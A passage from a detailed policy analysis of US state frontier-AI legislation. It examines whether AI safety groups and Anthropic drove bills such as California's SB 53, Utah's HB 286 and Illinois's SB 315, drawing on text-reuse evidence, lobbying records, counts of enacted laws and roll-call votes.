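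Audit requirements reveal more about the safety groups' influence, because those groups wanted them and most of the industry opposed them. Legislators removed them from the California and New York bills but kept them in Illinois, where large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A company can comply with the Illinois law through an equivalent federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project helped shape the Illinois text, and any influence he had is more likely to show in the audit requirement than in the definitions. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the industry's campaign against the bill, and that may have mattered more than who drafted it.

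*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This suggests that the template also makes sense to people who are not effective altruists.

### How researchers trace copied text

Political scientists and computer scientists study how laws spread by looking for text reuse, wording that two bills share. The simplest method cuts each bill into overlapping runs of a few words and counts the runs that appear in both. A more flexible method aligns two bills and finds long passages that match apart from a few inserted or altered words. Before comparing bills, researchers usually remove stock legal phrases, which can make unrelated bills look related. After finding a match, they check the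 dates to see which text came first.

The method misses a bill that copies an idea in new words. It also can't always show whether one bill copied another or both copied a third text, such as a draft that a lobbyist emailed to two legislators.

The Dossier claims that HB 286 copies SB 53 "almost word-for-word". HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have prohibited "materially false or misleading statements about covered risks". The California committee's summary of SB 53 has "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". If plurals are ignored, four of the six three-word sequences in each phrase are the same. That looks like copying, although "materially false or misleading" is also a stock phrase from securities law.

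By contrast, the bills' summaries describe the central duty in different words. HB 286's summary says developers must "create, implement, and publish public safety and child protection plans". The summary of SB 53 on CalMatters says they must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" a frontier AI framework. The duties are similar, but the quoted phrases share no run of three words. Official summaries paraphrase, so the operative sections of the bills may match more closely.

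The structure of the bills is better evidence than either phrase. HB 286 has the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53, requires the same published plans and summaries of risk assessments, and has similar whistleblower protections. The Dossier is right that HB 286's frontier provisions come from California's law. But SB 53 has no counterpart to HB 286's child protection plans, which would have applied to companies whose chatbots minors were likely to use, and HB 286's penalties match New York's. "Almost word-for-word" exaggerates how similar the two bills are as a whole, even if it is fair for some clauses.

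Other states are also combining child safety with rules for frontier models, as HB 286 does with its child protection plans, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*. The paper, from a free-market think tank that opposes many of these laws, describes the combination as a way around Trump's executive order, which exempts child safety laws.

Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, introduced her frontier bill, HB 4668, before Wiener added the frontier provisions to SB 53 in July 2025, so she cannot have copied them. She may have drawn on SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, or on advice from people who knew those bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups her bill with a Massachusetts bill and the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. A critic would say that one set of advocates produced that consensus. The dates rule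 out only the simplest version of this theory, in which other states were given California's finished law.

### Model bills from other interest groups

Researchers at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union conducted the most systematic search for copied AI bills. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026) reports their analysis of 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025. Co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian had warned Politico that effective altruists might crowd other concerns out of Congress.

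The researchers chose bills by keyword, then used topic modelling, which sorts documents by the words that tend to appear together. About 30 percent of the bills dealt with setting up task forces. Almost 500 state bills, including at least one from every state, concerned generative AI. Many of these dealt with election deepfakes or sexual images.

The researchers also compared the bills with model bills, which interest groups write for legislators to introduce. One model bill, written by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, openly served as the basis for a federal proposal, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. The software found substantial shared language in 11 other bills, in Congress and in states including Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Washington. A second model bill reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software. Recorded Future News had already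 linked it to six state bills, and the researchers found a seventh in Oklahoma.

The study can't rule out that AI safety groups supplied wording for state bills, because it ends before SB 53 acquired its frontier provisions and compares bills with only two known templates. But it does show that the practice is ordinary. A civil-rights organisation and a software company, with quite different aims, each got its wording into bills in several states. Researchers can use shared text to trace where a bill came from, but not to determine whether the people who wrote it had an ideology, a commercial interest or a good idea.

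### Six chatbot bills

A newer example involves the industry. In the first months of 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska worked on chatbot bills that resembled one Oregon had just passed. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared them and found three changes that favoured technology companies:

- Five of the six exempted chatbots that sit inside another service, which could spare companies such as Google and Meta. Georgia's was the exception.
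- The bills restricted who could sue, and the strictest left enforcement to the state attorney general alone.
- The rules for children applied only under narrow conditions. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only account holders.

Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google was "consistent" about what it wanted when it worked with legislators. The association itself objected to the rules for children, arguing that Hawaii's wording could force companies to verify users' ages or collect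 too much data about their behaviour.

The evidence against Google is the same kind as the evidence against Secure AI Project in Utah. In both cases, similar texts appeared in several states and a lobbyist supported them. If that proves safety groups wrote HB 286, it also proves Google wrote at least three of the chatbot bills. A more cautious conclusion is that both may have written bills, and the emails could help settle the question.

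States also copy from California without much help from either side. R Street's own example of "contagion" is a 2025 California law that made large platforms label AI-generated content. Newsom had to ask the legislature to fix the law, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. Such labels have little to do with human extinction, so the example suggests that a law can spread from California to other states without a network of effective altruists promoting it.

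### How many state AI laws concern frontier models

Sacks said that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the states' regulatory frenzy. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* quotes his 2026 argument that 1,200 AI bills introduced that year meant "50 states going in 50 different directions".

Most introduced bills do not become law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from a firm that tracks legislation for corporate clients, counted 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 136 (12 percent) had become law by late November. That rate is within the usual range for state legislation. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, to include self-driving cars, facial recognition and study committees.

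Of the 136 laws, 110 put no obligations on private companies that build or use AI. The largest group, 65 laws, restricted deepfakes. Only 26 contained specific duties for private companies, and most were narrow. Nevada barred utilities from letting AI make the final decision about shutting off service in a disaster. California required food delivery apps to let customers reach a human. Only one of the 26, SB 53, was a frontier AI law, because Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

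Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, used these figures in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a longer count that covers 276 AI-related laws states enacted between 2023 and 2025. He found that 33, from 12 states, regulated developers or businesses that use AI. The other 243 did things like fund university research or extend child pornography laws to AI-generated images.

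Hayden's institute favours state regulation, and he wrote the memo to argue against the White House's plan to override it. This shows in his conclusion that the laws reveal "what Americans want", since they show what legislators passed, which may differ. He also describes the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, including provisions later removed in negotiations with the governor. Neither problem much affects the count, which anyone can check against the statutes.

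The two frontier laws of those three years, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, make up 0.7 percent of the 276 laws in Hayden's count and 6 percent of the 33 that regulate companies.

Other counts differ severalfold because they define AI laws differently, but the share of frontier laws stays small. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers only bills that could affect private companies and lists 210 in 2025, of which 20 had passed by publication. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts many more, with 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. That count excludes the Illinois law, which Pritzker signed five days later. According to Tam's *United States*, Connecticut has also adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Including the Illinois and Connecticut laws gives four frontier laws out of about 270, or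 1.5 percent.

Introduced bills might be a better measure of a frenzy than enacted ones. Even if legislators had introduced 50 frontier bills in 2025, far more than anyone in the dispute has named, those bills would have made up about 4 percent of MultiState's total.

### What drives the other laws

Brennen, who runs a technology policy centre at New York University, found that AI laws did not cluster by party. If one company or movement lay behind the surge, they should cluster where it has allies. By July 2026, 61 percent of states under full Republican control (the governorship and both chambers) and 69 percent of those under full Democratic control had enacted AI laws that year. Republicans and Democrats often chose the same subjects. In 2025 only California and New York had passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. In the first half of 2026, 14 more states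 did, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control.

The two parties differed on details, with Republicans more likely to want strict age checks and parental oversight. A single author would probably have produced more uniform bills. News reports of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots are a simpler explanation for why so many legislators took up the subject at once.

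Brennen also thinks the White House may have influenced which laws states passed. Trump's executive order said that federal law should leave states free to legislate on child safety and data centres, and states were active on both in 2026. By July, 29 states had enacted AI laws, down from 39 a year earlier. The timing doesn't prove that the order caused these changes, and data centres would have attracted attention anyway because of electricity prices. Still, the order is at least as plausible an influence on the 2026 laws as Anthropic is.

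Anthropic did try to influence some state AI laws. Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026) reports that James Hartmann, Anthropic's regional lead for state and local government affairs, said the company supported Illinois rules on publishing safety frameworks, disclosing test results and reporting incidents. But Anthropic has no obvious connection to 65 laws on deepfakes or to Oregon's rule about who may call themselves a nurse.

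Sacks could reasonably reply that a simple count treats all laws as equally important. One law in California can bind the world's leading AI companies wherever they sell, while most of the 276 affect few businesses. If that is what he meant, Anthropic's role was significant, though it shared the credit with Wiener, the sponsors and Newsom's panel. But in the same sentence he said that the frenzy was "damaging the startup ecosystem", and the laws that Anthropic backed place few duties on start-ups. Anthropic had no visible part in most of the laws that do affect start-ups, such as rules on hiring software or medical chatbots.

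### The test of regulatory capture

If Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is right, the laws that Anthropic supported should weigh most heavily on smaller companies. SB 53 sorts developers into three groups:

| Developer | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No model trained with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Above 10^26 operations, revenue of $500 million or less | A short public report on each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protections |
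| Above 10^26 operations, revenue over $500 million | All of these, plus the safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and an anonymous reporting channel for staff |

Almost every start-up falls into the first group. For developers in the second group, the public report must include little more than the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, which any company that has the money to train such a model can provide.

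The change in the revenue threshold also fits the theory poorly. Earlier in 2025 the threshold for a large developer was $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. This spared companies between the two figures the requirements for large developers, and those companies are the fast-growing challengers that an established firm would most want to slow down. Anthropic supported the bill with the higher threshold.

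The strongest demand to cover smaller developers came from opponents of the bill. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade groups whose members include some of the largest technology companies, wrote that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". Newsom's panel had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms can build powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The trade groups may have wanted to weaken the case for the bill more than to burden small firms, but critics would have called the same letter proof of regulatory capture if Anthropic had written it.

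There is clearer evidence that SB 53 gives Anthropic a different commercial advantage, over large rivals that publish less about safety. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It added that without the law, companies might cut back on safety disclosures to compete. Complying therefore costs Anthropic very little and costs those rivals more, a benefit Anthropic more or less acknowledged when it spoke of "a level playing field". But the rivals at a disadvantage are other giants, not start-ups. The sums are also small, since the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company that has just crossed the law's revenue threshold.

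Illinois's audits could cost more. The Center for American Entrepreneurship, which speaks for start-ups, objected in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that nobody yet has the infrastructure to carry them out credibly. If only a few firms can do audits, they will charge high prices, and those prices will burden a developer that has just passed $500 million more than Google. Companies that sell audits would also gain, much as Gray Swan might have gained from SB 1047.

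Start-ups that build on other companies' models also worry about who is responsible when an outside firm substantially modifies a frontier model. The trade groups complained that SB 53 left this unclear. Their proposed fix would have protected the original developer, which is usually the larger company.

The exemption for small companies may change. Staff of the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the thresholds to need revision because, as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model will need less computing power. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change them. If Anthropic lobbied to bring smaller developers under the full set of duties while its own practices already met them, Sacks would have a much better case than he had in 2025.

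## Utah's HB 286 and the campaign in Republican states

HB 286, the frontier AI bill that failed in Utah in March 2026, is a better test than California's bills of whether the groups hide their role, because Utah doesn't share California's custom of naming a bill's outside sponsors. Critics also cite it as the main example of child safety being used as cover for another agenda.

### From the donation to the memo

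Secure AI Project had a registered lobbyist in Utah from October 2025. On 14 January 2026, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the state House who was running for the state Senate. Five days later, on the eve of the legislative session, Fiefia unveiled HB 286, according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?*. Around the same time, the Washington Examiner reported, Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, to lobby for the bill. Secure AI Project and Encode also commissioned a poll that found about 90 percent support for it.

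A House committee heard the bill on 27 January. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) record that Fiefia presented it with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor, Secure AI Project's policy director. Fiefia told the committee about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide he blamed on a rushed release of ChatGPT. The committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 0, including Fiefia's own vote, with two members absent.

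The bill stalled on 5 February, when the House "circled" it, Utah's term for setting a bill aside without a vote. White House officials had probably begun calling Fiefia by then, since Axios' *Scoop* reported in mid-February that they had spent two weeks urging him to drop it. On 12 February the White House sent legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The memo cited no law and proposed no changes.

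The bill's supporters responded publicly. Encode paid for a mass-texting campaign that cited the poll and accused "an unelected White House bureaucrat" of overriding the people of Utah. The Child First Policy Center, a Utah group, spent a few thousand dollars on billboards to tell David Sacks to stay away from the state's AI bills, according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). But on 2 March House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill would probably not get a vote, and when the session closed on 6 March, the House filed it with the bills that had not passed (BillTrack50, 2026). The bill never left the House, so Broadband Breakfast's report that it died in the Senate is mistaken.

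### An outside operation or a local bill

The Dossier calls this "a sophisticated operation with a Republican mask" and says the activists recruited Fiefia and hired Curtis as cover. The Washington Examiner made a milder version of the case, reporting that two groups with progressive ties had been "quietly stoking" a fight among Republicans.

The bill's supporters say Utah was responding to real harm until Washington stopped it. Fiefia said he wanted AI to flourish "while ensuring strong protections for children". Adam Billen of Encode told the Examiner that his group had worked in Utah with policymakers, organisations and bereaved parents from both parties. The conservative Institute for Family Studies argued that the White House had broken a promise. Trump's December 2025 executive order had exempted child safety laws, and Sacks had said the administration would leave them alone. The Examiner,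 whose reporters had treated the bill with suspicion, also ran an opinion piece defending it, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*.

Nobody denies that national groups helped with the bill, or that the White House fought it. The dispute is over whether the groups concealed what they did, whether they used Fiefia to advance their own agenda, and whether the bill would have done much for children.

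### What the groups disclosed

Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reproduces the press release announcing the bill. The release quotes officials from Encode and Secure AI Project and ends with a paragraph describing each group. On the day of the hearing, the Deseret News (2026) reported that Fiefia had developed the bill with "a number of national groups", though it did not name them.

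| What the groups did | What the public could learn at the time |
|---|---|
| Lobbied in Utah | Lobbyists' names and clients, from the state register |
| Helped to develop the bill | Both groups' names, from the press release; Wisor's, from the hearing |
| Gave Fiefia $10,000 (Encode) | Nothing from the press release; the gift appears in public records |
| Paid for the poll | Nothing from the text of the press release, which cites "a recent statewide survey" |
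| Raised their own money | Some of Encode's funders; none of Secure AI Project's |

One organisation's policy director sat beside the bill's sponsor at a public hearing, so the organisation was probably not trying to hide its part in the bill. The Examiner stated that the involvement of "liberal outside groups" had gone unreported. That is true of their politics and donors, but their work on the bill had been reported.

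The Dossier also suggests that the groups used the poll and the text messages to rush the bill through committee before anyone asked about money. The dates don't fit that account, because the messages complained about White House opposition, which Axios first reported nearly three weeks after the committee voted.

Critics have a better case about the poll. A voter who read on a billboard that "90%" of Utahns supported such legislation could not have known that the bill's backers had commissioned the survey. This is misleading, even though campaigns of all kinds do it.

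The donation is harder to judge. Utah bars campaign gifts to legislators during the session, so donors have a reason to give in early January. The bill must have been largely written by the 14th, so Fiefia can't have got the idea from the donation. Encode may have been rewarding him for taking the bill on, or helping a candidate it already liked. Either way, the group should have expected people to notice a $10,000 cheque to a sponsor five days before he unveiled the bill it wanted.

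The national groups were also partly responsible for Gordon-Levitt's appearance. The Deseret News reported that they had connected him with Fiefia. He was already in Utah for the Sundance Film Festival, although The Dossier writes that he flew to Salt Lake City to testify. The Dossier also counts him as part of the network because he spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2017. The state government had itself made him a featured speaker at its AI conference the month before his appearance, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *Acclaimed Actor, Filmmaker, and Entrepreneur Joseph Gordon-Levitt Joins 2025 Utah AI Summit* (2025) shows.

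### Fiefia's earlier work

Fiefia had his own reasons to distrust technology companies. The Associated Press reports that he worked in sales at Google and later managed a team that helped other companies use one of its early AI models. By his own account, he left convinced that the industry cared more about profit than people. In 2025, his first year in the legislature, he sponsored the Digital Choice Act, which requires social media companies to let users take their data and contacts to a rival service. In a report that year on Utah lawmakers who opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, FOX 13 News described him as the sponsor of several bills on privacy and technology.

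Protecting children online was also an established cause in Utah. The legislature had been passing laws on it since 2023, according to the Utah House of Representatives' *2026* (2026). The Utahns who spoke for HB 286 at the hearing had their own reasons to support it. They came from Utah Parents United and five other organisations concerned with children and technology. A bill tracker from Writing Partners (2026) also lists the Utah PTA in favour. The local coalition was somewhat smaller than it looked, because Melissa McKay is both president of the Digital Childhood Institute and policy director of the Child First Policy Center, and both groups sent a speaker.

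None of Fiefia's earlier bills dealt with catastrophic risk, though, and the frontier provisions of HB 286 come from California's SB 53. That half of the bill very likely reached him through Secure AI Project or Encode. Another possible source is the AI task force for younger state legislators that he co-chairs, whose members swap ideas for bills in video calls and group chats. Alex Bores, who carried New York's RAISE Act, is a member, but Encode had worked on that bill too.

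Fiefia was willing to cut parts of the bill's text, regardless of who supplied it. According to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026), he told the committee that he had already removed a compulsory outside audit, which the safety groups wanted in other states, and a requirement to create safety standards.

### Whether the child-safety duties had substance

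The Dossier calls the bill's child-safety language "mere window dressing", but the text that the committee approved doesn't support this. It applied to any large frontier developer running a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. These developers would have had to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing certain risks to children. The bill defined these risks as behaviour toward a minor that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, self-harm or severe emotional distress.

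The company would also have had to publish a summary of its child-safety assessments before putting a new model into the chatbot, and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Violations would have carried the same fines as violations of the catastrophic-risk rules. These duties would have covered every general-purpose model the company used in its chatbot, including those too small to count as frontier models. This level of detail suggests that the child-safety provisions were meant to have a practical effect.

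The industry took the bill's duties seriously. TechNet's Andrew Wood complained that the bill went well beyond California's and New York's laws and "improperly conflates" child safety with technical rules for frontier models. Fiefia himself called the child protection plan the more restrictive part of the bill.

The critics are right, however, that a legislator who cared only about children would have written a different bill. The bill would have imposed no duties on a companion app company that earned less than $500 million a year or rented its model from another company, however many teenagers used the app. It also set no minimum standard for the plans. In a case like Adam Raine's, it would have made OpenAI publish a summary of its tests before releasing the new version, but the state could not have delayed the release.

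Some of the most moving testimony concerned products the bill didn't cover. Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Utah, wrote to the state's leaders with eight other parents to ask them to revive HB 286. She told the Deseret News that TikTok's recommendations had driven her son to suicide. HB 286 covered chatbots, not social media feeds, but she supported it on the reasonable argument that AI companies were repeating what social media companies had done.

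Child safety also did not explain the other half of the bill, which would have required companies to guard their models against theft and to report every three months on catastrophic risks from models they used internally. Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids", which is also The Dossier's complaint. The supporters did emphasise child safety, the more popular part, as most politicians would, but they did not hide the rest. The press release opened with "the most severe risks" from advanced AI, and mentioned public safety alongside children throughout.

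### Why the bill died

The White House probably killed HB 286, as supporters and critics agree. McKay said the memo had caused enough confusion "to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. The Dossier credited the White House for the same reason. However, the House had set the bill aside a week before the memo, and the Deseret News reported that leaders cancelled the vote because of unresolved questions. White House calls may have raised some of those questions.

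Utah's leaders had their own objections. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, who had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying models. Mike McKell, HB 286's Senate floor sponsor, called the White House's engagement "refreshing" and was ready to abandon the bill.

The leaders preferred HB 438, Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required suppliers to adopt safety protocols and submit them to independent evaluation. It focused more narrowly on child safety than HB 286 and drew on recommendations from the state's AI policy lab. It passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Since the Senate did not pass that bill, HB 286 might well have failed even without the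 memo. HB 286 never reached a vote in either chamber, which is hard to reconcile with the Dossier's description of it as "at the edge of passage".

### Nebraska and Tennessee

Secure AI Project and Encode ran similar campaigns in two other Republican states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported that in Nebraska they hired lobbyists from the same firm within days of each other in early January, and together spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. Senator Tanya Storer introduced their preferred bill, LB 1083, on 15 January. In Tennessee, too, they registered lobbyists before the bill was introduced and seemed to share a firm.

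This is strong evidence for claim 1, at least for these two groups, because organisations that happened to agree would be unlikely to choose the same lobbyists in the same week. It doesn't show who approached whom. Secure AI Project told the Examiner that elected officials often come to it first, but has not said which officials did.

The charge about children fits Nebraska less well. Storer's *Introducer's Statement of Intent LB1083* put "public safety" ahead of children, and the bill's title did not mention children. At the hearing, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project testified for the bill under his group's name. The state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance also spoke in favour, and nobody spoke against it.

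The committee then replaced the bill's entire text and approved it 7 to 0, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). The new text came from another senator's bill on human-like chatbots and was in some ways much tougher. It would have barred minors from such chatbots and let users sue. The legislature shelved that version on 17 April, the day the governor signed a different chatbot law that had passed 49 to 0.

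The White House also influenced Tennessee's bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, the Republican senator Ken Yager, telling a committee on 7 April that he had amended it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a call that morning. He said that it now regulated "only chatbots". Doris kept promoting the bill and told a state advisory council that the new text included the White House's feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*. His group's continued support without the frontier rules would suggest that child safety was not only a cover, but StateScoop described the amended bill as still covering catastrophic risks, so it is unclear how much Doris had given up. The legislature instead sent the governor a separate chatbot bill that had passed both chambers unanimously.

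The best evidence of concealment in any of these states also comes from Tennessee. The Examiner reported that Encode and Secure AI Project, which are based in Washington and San Francisco, run a group there called Tennesseans for AI Safety, a name that suggests a local movement. This is much closer to astroturfing, the practice of presenting a funded campaign as a spontaneous popular one, than anything the groups did in Utah. How close depends on whether the group tells Tennesseans who runs it and how many of them have joined.

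### Florida and the limits of the network

The Dossier counts Florida among the states with "parallel legislation", but Florida's bill had a different origin and purpose. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, backed an AI Bill of Rights that would have given parents controls over children's use of AI and stopped AI systems from using people's likenesses without permission. The Senate passed it in early March. House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to take it up, saying he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. DeSantis then put AI on the agenda of a special session.

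The bill had little to do with frontier models, and the Examiner did not trace any of the two groups' lobbying to Florida. DeSantis is also unlikely to be acting on behalf of progressive donors. His campaign is better evidence that some Republicans want AI laws for their own reasons.

Florida also complicates a White House official's claim to Axios that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children. The claim is more plausible for Nebraska and Tennessee, where chatbot laws went ahead after legislators removed the frontier rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* likewise describes the administration as concentrating on California-style safety requirements. But in Utah it rejected the whole of HB 286 without offering to keep the part on children, and parental controls were central to the Florida bill. In Missouri it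 targeted a bill on who pays when an AI system causes harm. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the White House had called the bill's conservative sponsor to discuss softening it.

### The Republican legislators' letter

On 3 March, 51 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump, asking him to stop trying to block state AI laws. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they objected to pressure on "lawmakers in Utah and other states" and appealed to states' rights. The signatories came from 22 states, with 13 from Ohio. Only two were from Utah. Fiefia was not one of them, but Paul Cutler, vice chair of the committee that had approved HB 286, was.

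MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026) states that Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter. The letter does not mention the group. The group's announcement, Rocco's *50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead*, says that the legislators sent the letter but not who gathered the signatures. The group promoted the letter openly, but a reader might reasonably have thought it was the legislators' own initiative.

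The signatures still matter, since Republicans had little to gain from publicly contradicting a Republican president. But only about one in 80 of the country's roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators signed, which is too few to call a revolt. Not all the signatories wanted frontier AI bills, either. Thad Claggett of Ohio, for instance, was sponsoring a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood, and planned to ask the White House for its views once the text was ready.

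### Fiefia's Senate race

Fiefia's opponent in the Republican primary was Dan McCay, a sitting state senator who welcomed HB 286's failure. McCay told the Associated Press that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". Fiefia made AI one of the main issues of his campaign and defended his break with Trump as a matter of states' rights. On 23 June he won with 69.5 percent of the vote to McCay's 30.5 percent.

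In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), the political scientist Damon Cann attributed the result to Fiefia's energy and popularity and to some voters' anger at McCay over a new state flag. He did not mention AI regulation, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a vote for HB 286. But a White House memo against the bill, Fiefia's best known, clearly hadn't destroyed Fiefia's support among Republican voters, who knew by then that the administration opposed it.

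Fiefia won the seat in November, becoming Utah's first Tongan American state senator, as KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol* reported. After HB 286 failed, he had said he would work with industry and others to refine its approach. He can introduce a new version when the legislature meets in January 2027.

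## Evidence from votes, coalitions and opinion polls

HB 286 never reached a floor vote in Utah, so its failure is poor evidence of what legislators or voters wanted. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois did vote on frontier AI bills, and most of those votes were decided by large margins. Pollsters have also often asked Americans about regulating AI. Supporters cite the votes and polls against claim 4, that the agenda comes from an ideology the public does not share. This evidence can help to show whether other people want the same rules, but not where the agenda came from.

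### The recorded votes

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) and *IL SB0315* (2026) give the roll calls for California and Illinois, and the New York State Senate (2026) records its vote on the RAISE Act amendments.

| Vote | For | Against | What members were voting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Senate, May 2025 | 37 | 0 | Whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster |
| SB 53, Assembly privacy committee, July 2025 | 10 | 0 | The same, plus transparency rules and outside audits |
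| SB 53, full Assembly, September 2025 | 59 | 7 | Transparency rules without the audits |
| SB 53, California Senate, September 2025 | 29 | 8 | The Assembly's version |
| RAISE Act amendments, New York Senate, January 2026 | 58 | 1 | A milder replacement for the text passed in June 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52 | 5 | Transparency rules and outside audits |
| SB 315, Illinois House, May 2026 | 110 | 0 | The same |

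The 37 to 0 Senate vote in May, which included all ten Republican senators, was on an earlier version of SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that April, describes only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and records no timely opposition. Wiener added the frontier transparency rules in July, and when the bill returned to the Senate in September, eight senators voted against it. Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight had supported the earlier version.

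The committee's 10 to 0 vote is better evidence, because the bill at that time included audits and a maximum penalty of $10 million. However, five of the committee's 15 members did not vote. California bills need a majority of all members, not just of those voting, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no and is less likely to offend the bill's author.

Some of the Assembly's support may also have been casual. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the Senate's final vote, gives the Assembly result as 45 to 7, not 59 to 7. Fourteen members probably added their votes after the bill had passed, which the Assembly allows.

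New York's 58 to 1 vote is even harder to interpret. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the text that legislators had passed in June 2025. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to California's SB 53, and legislative leaders then won back some stricter provisions. Voting no meant voting to keep the tougher law, so a senator who disliked AI regulation had as much reason to vote yes as one who had promised Hochul the changes.

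The Illinois votes are the best evidence that frontier AI rules have wide support among legislators. SB 315 was the strictest of the three laws, and Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network opposed it. Even so, eleven Republicans co-sponsored it, including the party's leaders in both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie. At least 32 of the 40 House Republicans voted for it.

Republicans could support the bill without opposing the whole industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took those endorsements as a sign that the leading companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome. Members also had little time to study the text. SB 315 had existed since January 2025 as a placeholder titled "Business-Tech", but Senator Edly-Allen filed the first AI amendment on 11 May 2026, and the bill had passed both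 chambers by 29 May. All 58 House co-sponsors added their names on the day of the House vote. Many of them probably trusted their leaders and the sponsor, as legislators do with most bills.

Wide margins are normal in state legislatures because leaders rarely call a vote they expect to lose, so comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 is more useful than looking at the margins alone. In the Assembly, 16 members voted against SB 1047 and 7 against SB 53, which suggests that narrowing the bill won some members over. But the Senate's final votes were almost the same, 30 to 9 on SB 1047 and 29 to 8 on SB 53, although SB 53 was far weaker. Some senators evidently objected to this kind of law whatever the details.

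### Who supported and opposed SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) ends with a list of 56 supporters, but Encode appears three times under different names, so there are 54 organisations. They fall roughly into the following groups, though some fit more than one.

| Kind of supporter | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 17 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research |
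| Children, parents and young people | 13 | Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Young People's Alliance |
| Consumers, privacy and technology accountability | 10 | Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action, Economic Security California Action |
| Companies and investors | 7 | Anthropic, Elicit, Trevi Digital Assets Fund |
| Labour | 3 | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, an ironworkers' council |
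| Universities and others | 4 | University of California, a laboratory at New York University |

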